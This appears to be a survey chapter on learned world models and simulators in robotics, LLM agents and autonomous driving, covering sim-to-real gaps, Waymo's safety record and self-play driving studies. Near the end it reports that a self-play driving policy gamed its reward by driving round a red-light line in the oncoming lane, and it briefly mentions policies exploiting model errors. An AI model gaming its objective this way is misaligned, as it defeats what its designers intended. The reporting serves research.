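A model may be trained to reduce the wrong errors. Programs that generate video usually learn by reducing the average error over all pixels in the next frame, so a slightly wrong patch of wall can count as much as a slightly wrong gap between a robot's gripper and a cup. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used five robotics simulators in place of real robots and surroundings.

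The baseline, an existing method called WMPO, trains a video model to predict the next frame and then improves the policy on rollouts inside it. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded 64.2% of the time after 10,000 rounds of training, 65.1% after 14,000 and 64.4% after 20,000. Repeated runs differ by about two points, so doubling the training in a video model with the same faults produced no measurable improvement.

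DRILL changes what the model learns to do. Write θ for the weights of the policy and φ for those of the world model. One step of practice inside the model produces the updated policy

θ⁺(φ) = θ + η · ∇_θ J_model(θ, φ),

where J_model is the policy's score in the model and η is a small step size. The usual method chooses φ to make the next frame accurate. DRILL chooses φ to make J_real(θ⁺(φ)), the updated policy's score in the target simulator, as high as possible. Success rose to 81.3% with the usual 10,000 rounds, even though across the five simulators the model's error in predicting the next frame was 17% larger than the baseline's.

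Some of that gain came from extra observations. To estimate J_real, DRILL runs 30 episodes in the target simulator in every round, or 300,000 over the whole training. At a minute each, these episodes would take a physical robot almost seven months. When Kang and colleagues estimated J_real from imagined episodes instead, the whole gain disappeared.

A version of DRILL that needs no extra episodes allows a cleaner comparison. It multiplies each prediction error by three factors: how often the current policy reaches that state, how much better or worse the action was than the alternatives, and the model's confidence in its prediction. This version reached 76.1%, so about 12 of the 17 points came from using the same recordings differently.

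Accuracy still helped. A competing method that rewards the model for correct predictions had a smaller pixel error than the baseline and reached 70.8%, and starting DRILL from that more accurate model gave 83.9%. Kang and colleagues also ran a control that practised directly on the same 300,000 episodes without a world model, and it succeeded only 28.5% of the time. That is surprisingly poor for so much practice, and a better-tuned control might do much better.

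Longer rollouts made the difference between the methods larger:

| Steps per imagined rollout | Baseline | DRILL, no extra episodes | Full DRILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 64.2% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| 200 | 49.8% | 70.5% | 78.6% |

The baseline gets steadily worse as rollouts get longer and errors compound. Full DRILL improves up to 100 steps, presumably because longer rollouts show the policy more of the task, and then declines. At five steps the two versions of DRILL are indistinguishable. The evidence comes from one group's preprint, and Kang and colleagues caution that real cameras and motors may behave differently.

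### Agents that can consult a simulator

MuZero and Dreamer follow fixed procedures for using their world models, but an agent built on a language model has to decide when to run a simulation and how to interpret the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families try actions in a simulator before taking them. The four kinds of task were crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

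The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so every prediction was right.

| Agent | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Share of tasks where it used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |

Six of the nine agents did worse on average when they had the simulator, two did slightly better and one did the same. When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before every action, average performance fell on every kind of task. Typical failures included going in circles and planning again after each simulation without moving forward. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, but hard tasks may simply have prompted more simulation, so the test that required simulation is better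 evidence that simulating did harm.

GPT-5 benefited from the simulator, with its success rate rising from 77% to 89% on the grid and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Even 14% is low for an agent with a perfect copy of the puzzle, since a simple search program could use the same copy to solve small Sokoban puzzles by trying sequences of pushes until one worked. These agents lacked a sense of when a simulation could change their choice, which the value of computation measures, and a way to keep track of what they had already tried.

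Qian and colleagues also offered the agents a video generator for questions about pictures. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed for any of the agents. The generator's predictions were sometimes faulty, and when agents made vague requests, it produced vague pictures that misled them further.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Qian and colleagues gave them instructions and examples but did not train them to use a simulator, and suggest such training as a remedy. Agents that had learned when to simulate might do much better.

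### What engineered simulators still do better

A person who writes a physics simulator can look up where any object is, set its mass, and run the same experiment twice with the same result. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 papers on world models published since 2018 to see how many of these abilities the learned models have. Of the 163 papers that presented a system, only 6 had a model that let the user look up an object's state or a physical quantity while it was running. In 45, the model produced depth or some other sensor reading besides ordinary colour images.

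Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is harder to get from a video model than from an engineered simulator. An engineered simulator computes whether the cup is on the shelf from its coordinates. With a video model, another network has to estimate this from the picture, and that estimate can be wrong too. Some quantities hardly show in a picture. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fingertip pressing with 3.2 or 4.1 newtons, which look almost the same on camera, although the difference can decide whether a delicate assembly works. ChronoDreamer, one of the systems they review, therefore learns to predict contact force directly, but its training data have to include force measurements.

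Learned models also don't guarantee that physical laws hold. The equations in a physics engine can enforce the conservation of momentum or stop one solid object from passing through another, whereas a video model learns what usually happens on screen. Wang and colleagues describe a test with 319 pairs of prompts that differ in one physical fact, such as the mass of an object. None of nine video models scored above 52%, and the average was much lower for changes in mass (14%) than for changes in colour or size (40%). Most papers also give little information on whether the same starting point and actions would produce the same rollout twice, which makes it hard to tell an improved policy from a lucky run.

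The survey counts what researchers wrote about and doesn't measure how well their systems work, so some models may have abilities that the papers don't mention. Learned models also have advantages, because nobody has to build each scene by hand and the images can be very realistic. In a study of GameNGen, a model that reproduces Doom at 20 frames per second, people could tell its images from real ones only 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GameNGen learned from 900 million frames that another program had collected by playing the real Doom.

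A learned model can also be good enough for practice without most of these abilities. The DIAMOND agent, trained inside a model of this type, averaged 146% of the human score on the two-hour Atari test. The model predicted images, and a separate network predicted the rewards and the end of the game.

Some recent systems divide the work between a conventional physics simulator and a learned video model. In RealWonder, the simulator first calculates roughly how things will move after a robot's action, and the video model then turns that result into realistic images. Because the physics comes from known equations, the learned model only has to supply the appearance.

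## Trials of simulator-trained robots on real hardware

Video games and simulated robot arms are convenient for testing a policy because a computer can score thousands of attempts overnight and nothing breaks. A physical robot is a harder test because it exposes the policy for the first time to conditions that the simulator left out.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate how much a simulator differs from the world from how much that difference matters to a particular policy. The first quantity has two parts:

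G_dyn = E_real[ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ]

G_perc = E_real[ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ]

Here T(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states after action a in state s, O(·|s) is the distribution of sensor readings in state s, and D is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. E_real averages over the states the robot visits and the actions it takes in the real world. G_dyn therefore measures the model's error in how things move, and G_perc measures its error in what the robot senses.

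For a policy π with expected reward J, the second quantity is

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

"Reality gap" can mean this loss of performance, but Aljalbout and colleagues call the loss the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the model error. They point out that nobody can remove the model error completely, or needs to, since a policy can do well despite it. A small G_perf does not guarantee success, because a hand that drops the block every time, both in the simulator and in the laboratory, has a gap of zero.

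### Where simulators of robots go wrong

Contact causes the most trouble. When a finger presses on a block, both surfaces deform, the friction depends on how fast they slide, and the contact can suddenly change from sticking to slipping. To run fast, simulators usually reduce the contact area to a few points and simplify the friction. Aljalbout and colleagues write that this can produce forces that should not exist, unstable grasps and unrealistic motion. Simulators also check for collisions only at fixed intervals. If the checks are 2 milliseconds apart, a fingertip moving at 1 metre a second can be up to 2 millimetres inside the block before the simulator detects the collision.

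Simulated motors usually deliver the requested force at once. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and they may not respond to very small commands. The manufacturer's control software sits between the policy and the motor, often with filters that the robot's owner cannot inspect. Hard acceleration also lowers the battery's voltage, which reduces the available force. Messages between a real robot's computers can arrive late or get lost.

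Simulators tend to oversimplify sensor errors. A typical simulator adds random noise of a fixed size to every reading. Real depth cameras, which measure distance, are less accurate further away and lose data at the edges of objects, and motion sensors drift. Colour images are especially hard to simulate because they depend on texture, lighting, reflections and lens flaws.

Robots also change with use as their parts wear and motors heat up, so a simulator that matched a robot when it was new may no longer match it.

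### What each remedy needs from the real world

The most direct remedy is to fit the simulator's parameters to measurements, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for their hand. Engineers call this *system identification*. It needs recordings of the robot in motion that distinguish between possible parameter values. Suppose a robot pushes a block with a force of 5 newtons and the block accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared. The block could have a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.41, or a mass of 1.25 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.31. Repeating this push would not distinguish the two cases, but a push of 8 newtons would, because the first block would accelerate at 4.0 metres per second squared and the second at 3.4. Without the second push, a method called simulation-based inference can estimate how probable each combination is, and engineers can train the policy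 on all the likely ones.

*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different friction, masses, delays, lighting and sensor noise, in the hope that the real world falls within the range. It can work with hardly any recordings, because choosing a plausible range takes less knowledge than finding the true value. However, it needs more computing and sometimes makes the policy perform worse. A policy that has to hold both slippery and rough cubes may grip them all tightly, even though a lighter grip would let it turn a rough cube faster.

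A policy with a memory can avoid this compromise by adjusting its grip to how the cube slides. A method called rapid motor adaptation trains this ability explicitly. In the simulator, where the friction and masses are known, one network condenses them into a short code that guides the policy, and another learns to estimate the code from the robot's recent movements. The real robot's first movements then supply the information about friction and mass that the simulator lacked.

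Neither remedy helps much if the simulator leaves out the effect that matters, such as a finger that bends. Researchers can then run the real robot, compare its movements with the simulator's predictions, and train a network on the differences. This *residual model* can correct the predicted state, or alter each action before the simulator carries it out so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did. There is little reason to trust it in conditions far from those of the real runs.

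Researchers can also mix simulated and real examples in one training set. The real examples are usually demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task, so each one takes that person's time.

The remaining approach, *real-to-sim-to-real*, builds the simulator from recordings of the actual scene, trains the policy there and then transfers it to the robot. Software can reconstruct shapes and appearance from photographs quite well, but photographs don't show weight or friction. Aljalbout and colleagues note that it is particularly hard to work out how parts move when nobody moved them during the recording. For example, a video in which a cupboard door stays shut may not show which way the door opens, or whether it opens at all.

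Designers can also avoid part of the problem by using depth images, which are easier to simulate than colour ones. They can also make the robot move slowly, so that it is less sensitive to delays and to errors in the simulated physics.

### A hand, a walking robot and a racing drone

In simulation, the robot-hand policy that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained typically reached 50 targets in a row, the most the test allowed. On the real hand, its median over ten trials was 13. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of 0 on the real hand. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without it.

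In 2019 OpenAI used the same type of hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, describes how training began with a single version of the simulator and a program widened each range whenever the policy had mastered its current limits. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them, and in the best runs sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand got through half of a full-length sequence in six of ten trials and through the whole sequence in two. The full sequence has 43 steps, counting turns of a face and flips of the cube, so a hand that gets each step right about 96% of the time completes the sequence in only about 20% of trials.

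For *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded the motors of a four-legged robot for under four minutes and trained a network to predict the force that each command produces. They added this network to the simulator. After hours of simulated training on one computer, the real robot could run faster than it ever had and get up after a fall. A year later, in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy on simulated ground that was always rigid. The real robot then walked through mud, snow and rubble without cameras or further training.

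*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone whose policy trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. The researchers then flew the drone for about 50 seconds, used the recordings to correct the simulator's aerodynamic forces and position estimates, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had each practised on the track for a week, and it flew the fastest race.

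If the drone and its opponents were equally good, the drone would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The result therefore shows that the drone flew at the level of champions, but it is weaker evidence that the drone was better than they were. Four of its ten defeats came from hitting the opponent and four from hitting a gate. Unlike the human pilots, it could not carry on after a crash, and it relied on the track looking much as it had when the team collected its data.

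| Robot | Training in the simulator | Real data used for the simulator | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a block (2018) | about 100 years of experience | a few minutes of finger movement | median of 13 targets in a row (50 in the simulator) |
| Hand with Rubik's cube (2019) | about 13,000 years of experience | recordings to fit the parameters | 2 of 10 full sequences |
| Four-legged robot (2019) | hours on one computer | under 4 minutes of motor recordings | fastest run of that robot, and recovery from falls |
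| Racing drone (2023) | 100 million steps in 50 minutes | about 50 seconds of flight | 15 of 25 races won |

The robots with the least simulated experience did best. The hands' policies were trained on thousands of processor cores and the other two robots' policies on a single machine each, so extra computing did not make up for what the hands' simulators left out.

### Why walking and flying came first

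A drone in flight has no contact with solid objects, so its motion depends on its weight, its propellers and the air. A few seconds of flight show which effects the equations leave out. A walking robot touches the ground only with its feet, and its movement depends mostly on its own body. Because its body is the same on any terrain, four minutes of motor recordings remain useful wherever the robot goes.

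A robot that handles objects faces new unknowns with each one. Knowing the friction of one mug is little help in predicting that of a wet plate, and a soft object keeps changing shape. Sixty numbers described the hand and its block, but a towel represented as a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500 numbers for the positions alone, and folding hides much of it. In a cluttered box, one push can move several touching objects, so small errors in the friction can change which one falls over.

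Mistakes are also easier to recover from in walking. A robot whose foot slips can catch itself with the next step, whereas a dropped cube ends the attempt. The early walking and flying policies also avoided the need for realistic simulated images. The four-legged robots relied on sensors in their own bodies, and the drone's policy received estimates of position and speed that separate software had computed from camera images.

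Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations, but they are consistent with the problems that remain. Aljalbout and colleagues list contact, deformation and variations in material as open challenges in simulating motion, and producing realistic images as another open challenge.

### Humanoids and objects since 2025

Humanoid robots are less stable than four-legged ones, and a tall robot can break when it falls. Much of the progress on humanoids has come from combining earlier methods. One approach first trains a "teacher" policy using information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction of the ground, and then trains a "student" policy to imitate it using the robot's own sensors. Radosavovic and colleagues used this method in 2024 to make a full-sized humanoid walk.

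Quick, athletic movements need a more accurate simulator. For *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid to copy the jumps and kicks of human athletes, recorded what the real robot did, and learned a correction to the simulated robot's actions so that the simulator reproduced the recorded movements. After further training with the correction, the robot's deviation from the intended movement fell by up to about half. On the physical robot they corrected only the ankles, because learning a correction for every joint would have taken far more real data. The drone had the same remedy, but a humanoid has many more joints, and every recording puts some strain on them.

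For tasks that involve handling objects, training on a mix of simulated and real data has in many cases worked better than training on simulated data alone. Maddukuri and colleagues report in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) that adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on real robots by 38% on average, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. The simulated examples cover a much wider range of object positions than a person has time to demonstrate, and the real ones train the policy on real images and contact.

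World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that learned complex tasks with "zero real-world training data" and then worked for hours on physical robots. These are the company's claims about its own product, and independent researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone could rely on the results.

The phrase "zero real-world training data" describes only the policy's training, because the simulator is made from real recordings. Before any training, World Labs captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and uses them to build the simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position thousands of times. By the data processing inequality, these variations add no information about that particular scene, though they may make the captured information far more usable for training.

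### Learned simulators and real robots

A learned simulator has two possible uses in robotics. It can produce training data, or it can replace the laboratory as a place to test policies. For the second, the question is how well simulated scores predict real ones, and a common answer is the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. If policy i scores x_i in the simulator and y_i on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

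r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)² ).

A correlation r near 1 means policies that do better in the simulator also do better in reality, but the scores themselves may differ. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time on the robot and 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in the simulator, r is 1 although every simulated score is 20 percentage points too low. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing the best policy but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to use.

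In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026), Wang, Chou and colleagues test a learned model called 3D World Simulator on a robot with two arms. The model turns the pictures from several depth cameras into a cloud of points in space, and predicts how a compressed version of that cloud will change after each action. It can therefore show the scene from any angle, whereas most video models predict flat images. It also predicts what touch sensors on the fingertips would register. The team recorded about 200 episodes, or two hours, for each of six tasks, such as folding a cloth and threading a rope. When run for 200 steps on its own predictions, the model was on average closer to the recordings than six competing models in images, depth, shape and touch.

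For three of their tasks, researchers collected 100 demonstrations on the real robot and 100 in simulation, and trained four kinds of policy on each set. On the real robot, the policies trained on simulated demonstrations did about as well as those trained on real ones. In an assembly task, policies trained on simulated sight and touch did much better than policies trained on real images without touch.

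That comparison slightly favors the simulator. The model had already learned from about 200 real episodes per task, so the robot had done more work for the simulated demonstrations than for the real ones. A policy trained on all the real recordings would have been a stronger baseline. The benefit comes after training, when the model can produce more demonstrations, or show them from new camera positions, without using the robot.

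Wang, Chou and colleagues also compared simulated scores with real ones. They ran policies saved at different stages of training both in the model and on the robot, from 20 starting positions per task. They describe the correlation as strong for all three tasks, but 20 attempts give only a rough success rate. A policy that succeeds 10 times out of 20 could have a true rate between 27% and 73%, so this test can separate good policies from bad ones but not two good ones from each other. On the project's web page, the team warns users of a demonstration that the cloth "will look strange" if they move the arms to places missing from the training data.

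The team trained a second version of the model on more than 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects. They then used it to plan how a robot arm should move a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth. The training had not included any of these objects or that arm. For unfamiliar objects, the model predicted shapes better than competing methods did, but it predicted images less well.

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger, general simulator for many robots. The simulator began as an ordinary video generator and was then trained on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 types of robot, 84% of them real and the rest simulated. The team ran eight policies of very different quality, each from the same 300 starting states. The success rates in PrimeSim correlated at 0.99 with the reference rates, ranked all eight policies correctly, and were off by 2.8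 points on average and 7 at most.

The reference, however, was the physics simulator LIBERO, not a robot. The experiment shows that a learned model can reproduce an engineered one very closely, which is probably easier than reproducing a real kitchen, because LIBERO's physics is already simplified. Davies and colleagues say that all their tests of policies running inside PrimeSim come from simulation, and that whether PrimeSim can substitute for physical hardware remains an open question.

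The comparison model in that experiment was another video generator, which the team had adjusted to LIBERO. Despite a correlation of 0.91, it underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, and it tended to underrate better policies more. Tests on hardware should look for this error, because a laboratory that uses a simulator to pick the best of several good policies needs it to be accurate for those policies.

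Davies and colleagues also improved a policy by training it only inside PrimeSim. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The policy had therefore not learned to exploit the model's errors in this short run of 200 training steps, though longer training would give it more opportunity to do so.

Other results suggest that contact is as hard for learned simulators as for engineered ones. On a benchmark that tests whether learned models behave like simulators, PrimeSim scored 85.7 for not inventing contacts that never happened, but 37.1 for how objects respond when a robot pushes, pulls or drops them. The second score was the lowest of its five, though the five competing models scored only between 22 and 25 on the same measure. Given recordings from a setting it had not trained on, PrimeSim moved the robot's arms accurately, but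 the cloth drifted away from the commanded movement once there was a lot of contact. Briefly adjusting the model with data from the new setting corrected most of the drift, but this requires a small number of real recordings from each new setting.

### The case for training on the robot itself

Some researchers would rather skip the simulator, because the real world contains every effect that simulators leave out and needs no extra programming. They can buy a Rubik's cube for a robot to practise with, whereas a simulated cube that twists and jams like a real one can take weeks to build. Soft toys, cables and packaging are even harder to simulate. Researchers who build a simulator still have to test its policies on a real robot, so they need a laboratory anyway.

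Learning on hardware has also become much faster. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used the Dreamer method on physical robots, and a four-legged one learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports nearly perfect success on tasks such as assembling computer parts. Most of the tasks took one to two and a half hours of real practice, during which a person corrected the arm when it went wrong. If an hour or two of real practice is enough, it isn't worth spending weeks building a simulator.

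The reply to this argument is that these were single tasks in a fixed place. As a robot learns to do more things in more places, training it may remain practical while measuring its performance does not. With a true success rate p and N attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/N). For p = 50%, that is 11 points after 20 attempts and 0.7 points after 5,000. Reliably detecting an increase in the success rate from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 attempts with each version. At a minute per attempt, the two versions together need 200 hours of robot time to detect one small improvement on one task, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

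Old recordings also become less useful whenever the team changes the robot. After a gripper change or a camera move, last year's demonstrations no longer match the robot, and people have to collect new ones. A simulator can generate new demonstrations automatically once someone has updated the model of the robot.

Defenders of real-world training can rightly answer that a simulated test is only as useful as its agreement with reality, which somebody has to measure on hardware. But even a moderately good simulator can reduce the number of real attempts needed. Suppose a team runs 20 attempts on the robot, repeats each in the simulator from the same starting position, and then runs thousands more in the simulator alone. It can use the matched pairs to correct the simulated average. If the outcomes of matched attempts have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − 0.8²,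 or 36%, of what the real attempts alone would give. The 20 real attempts then give about the same precision as 56 would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.3, they give the precision of only 22.

Simulation therefore saves the least where simulators are worst, currently with cloth, cables and crowded boxes, which are also expensive to test by hand. Aljalbout and colleagues leave open whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics. They ask whether the work of making simulated data realistic enough for large robot models will limit how much can be produced.

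## The record in driving, weather forecasting and protein structure

A simulator needs rules for how things change, a starting state, a score, and a model of how any other agents behave. Driving, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes have long records outside the laboratory, and each is hard to simulate for a different reason. Engineers understand how a car moves, but nobody can write down what the other drivers will do. Meteorologists have the equations of the atmosphere but only scattered measurements of its current state. For a protein, chemists know both the physical laws and the starting point, but the calculation takes too long.

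### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo (2021), reported more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation, about a thousand simulated miles for each real one. According to Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021), the simulator drew on those 20 million miles, federal crash data, and naturalistic studies, which record how ordinary people drive. Simulating variations on those records gave the software more practice but no new information about how people behave on the road.

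According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company now gives its simulated mileage only as "billions", so outsiders can't tell how the ratio of simulated to real miles has changed.

Waymo's newest simulator, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, is a learned model called the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos and generates scenes that a user can move around in. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, the laser measurements of distance that its cars use. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive with the car going ahead where it actually gave way, change the weather, or convert a dashcam video into what the car's own sensors would have recorded. Because Genie 3 learned from videos recorded outside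 Waymo, they can also simulate things that Waymo's cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant.

This provides more observations, but videos are better evidence of some things than of others. A video of a flooded street shows how the water looks but seldom how deep it is, and the depth determines whether a car can get through. The announcement contains only demonstrations, with no measurement of how closely the simulated road users behave like real ones.

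### What the roads turned up

One of the simulated scenes Waymo published in February was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. On 20 April, during a storm in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles for a software update, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car down, but on faster roads it could still continue into the water. As a temporary measure, Waymo restricted where its cars go in heavy rain. A real storm exposed the fault, and Waymo's engineers can now simulate thousands of floods on fast roads, with different depths and speeds.

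Other recalls followed the same pattern. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. In December 2025, when much of San Francisco lost power, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. The harm came from many cars stopping at once, which a simulation of a single car's journey would not reveal.

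School buses are a more awkward case because they are common. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses that had their red lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is now asking whether the fix worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Its query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That doesn't prove the fix failed, since the fleet was also driving more and people may report more incidents once they know to look. Waymo reported no collisions. Still, if cars keep mishandling an event that engineers can easily anticipate, the simulated version may lack something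 that matters in the real one.

Simulation also can't establish how often something happens in the real world. An engineer can simulate a million school-bus stops, but the crash rate depends on how many stops a car encounters in a week and how the children behave, which can only be learned by observing real roads.

### How safe the cars have been

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The figures below run to June 2026.

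| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Because chance has a large effect on such a small count, the true expected number could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, so the reduction is probably at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

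The human benchmark is harder to establish because it comes from police reports on passenger vehicles, and people don't report every crash. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also adjusts for its cars spending more time in the riskier parts of each city. Waymo's percentage advantage varies widely between cities, mostly because the human rate does. The injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56.

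CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) objects that the benchmark includes old cars as well as new ones, and that a comparison with new cars that have modern driver assistance might look less impressive. That comparison would be useful for deciding whether to replace a new car's driver, but the average driver is closer to the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer.

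The comparison between Waymo and human drivers was not a randomized experiment. Waymo decides where and when its cars run and can withdraw them during a storm, while the human benchmark includes driving in storms. The comparison covers surface streets, so it has little bearing on the freeway construction zones. Deaths are too rare to compare, because at the US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports that other researchers can download.

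The record is even weaker evidence about simulation. Waymo's cars have sensors that are better than human eyes, and alcohol never impairs their driving. Nobody has run a comparison fleet without the simulated miles, so the crash figures can't show how much those miles contributed.

### Learning to drive from copies

Training a driver with no human examples is a more direct test of simulation. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with the simulator GIGAFLOW. One network of six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each receives rewards for reaching its destination, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and penalties for running red lights.

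The simulator gives each copy different weights on these rewards, because copies that all drove alike would be poor practice for real traffic. Some drivers are cautious, many are willing to run a light, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver sees the others' positions and speeds but not their weights or destinations, so it has to cope with any of them. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometres, that comes to less than $8,000.

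Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised program on three independent tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. On nuPlan, which uses recorded street scenes, it scored 93.8 out of 100. In 44,097 Waymax scenes it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the cars were already touching when the scene began or another simulated car swerved into the policy's car.

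No person reacts to the policy in any of the three tests. Simple rules control the other cars, which in Waymax follow paths that people once drove. The policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in GIGAFLOW itself, where every driver was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but they share the road with other human drivers. The study also does not test perception, because the policy receives exact descriptions of nearby objects instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say such policies must be transferred to real cars before anyone can claim they work there.

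The distance driven in simulation may matter less than it seems. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test after a thousandth as many training samples, though it used a similar amount of computing because its simulator was slower.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99. The policies had much less experience (57 years for one network and 630 for the other) and were about a tenth of the size, so the gap doesn't show that Apple's result was a fluke. Early policies took corners at impossible speeds until the team limited the tyres' grip. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane, and the policy sometimes avoided the penalty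 by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. This is model exploitation, like the tricks that stopped the monsters in Doom from shooting.

Without data on human behaviour, self-play can settle on conventions that people don't share, as it did in Diplomacy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, say that this happens in driving too. They added a training term that pulls the policy towards recorded human driving, and needed only 30 minutes of recordings, about 2,500 times less than comparable imitation-learning methods. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policies coordinated well with recorded human trajectories that they had not trained on. Recorded drivers can't respond to the car, so this is weaker evidence than a drive among people.

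If half an hour of driving is enough, self-play needs only a few additional observations, and they are easy to collect. That is plausible for ordinary traffic, because people repeatedly follow a few conventions. But half an hour of driving is unlikely to include a power cut or a flood.

### The state of the air

Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and apply the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each. Modellers know these laws well, although they have to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. Forecasting involves no opponents or negotiation, but forecasters don't know the temperature, wind and humidity in every box at the start of the forecast.

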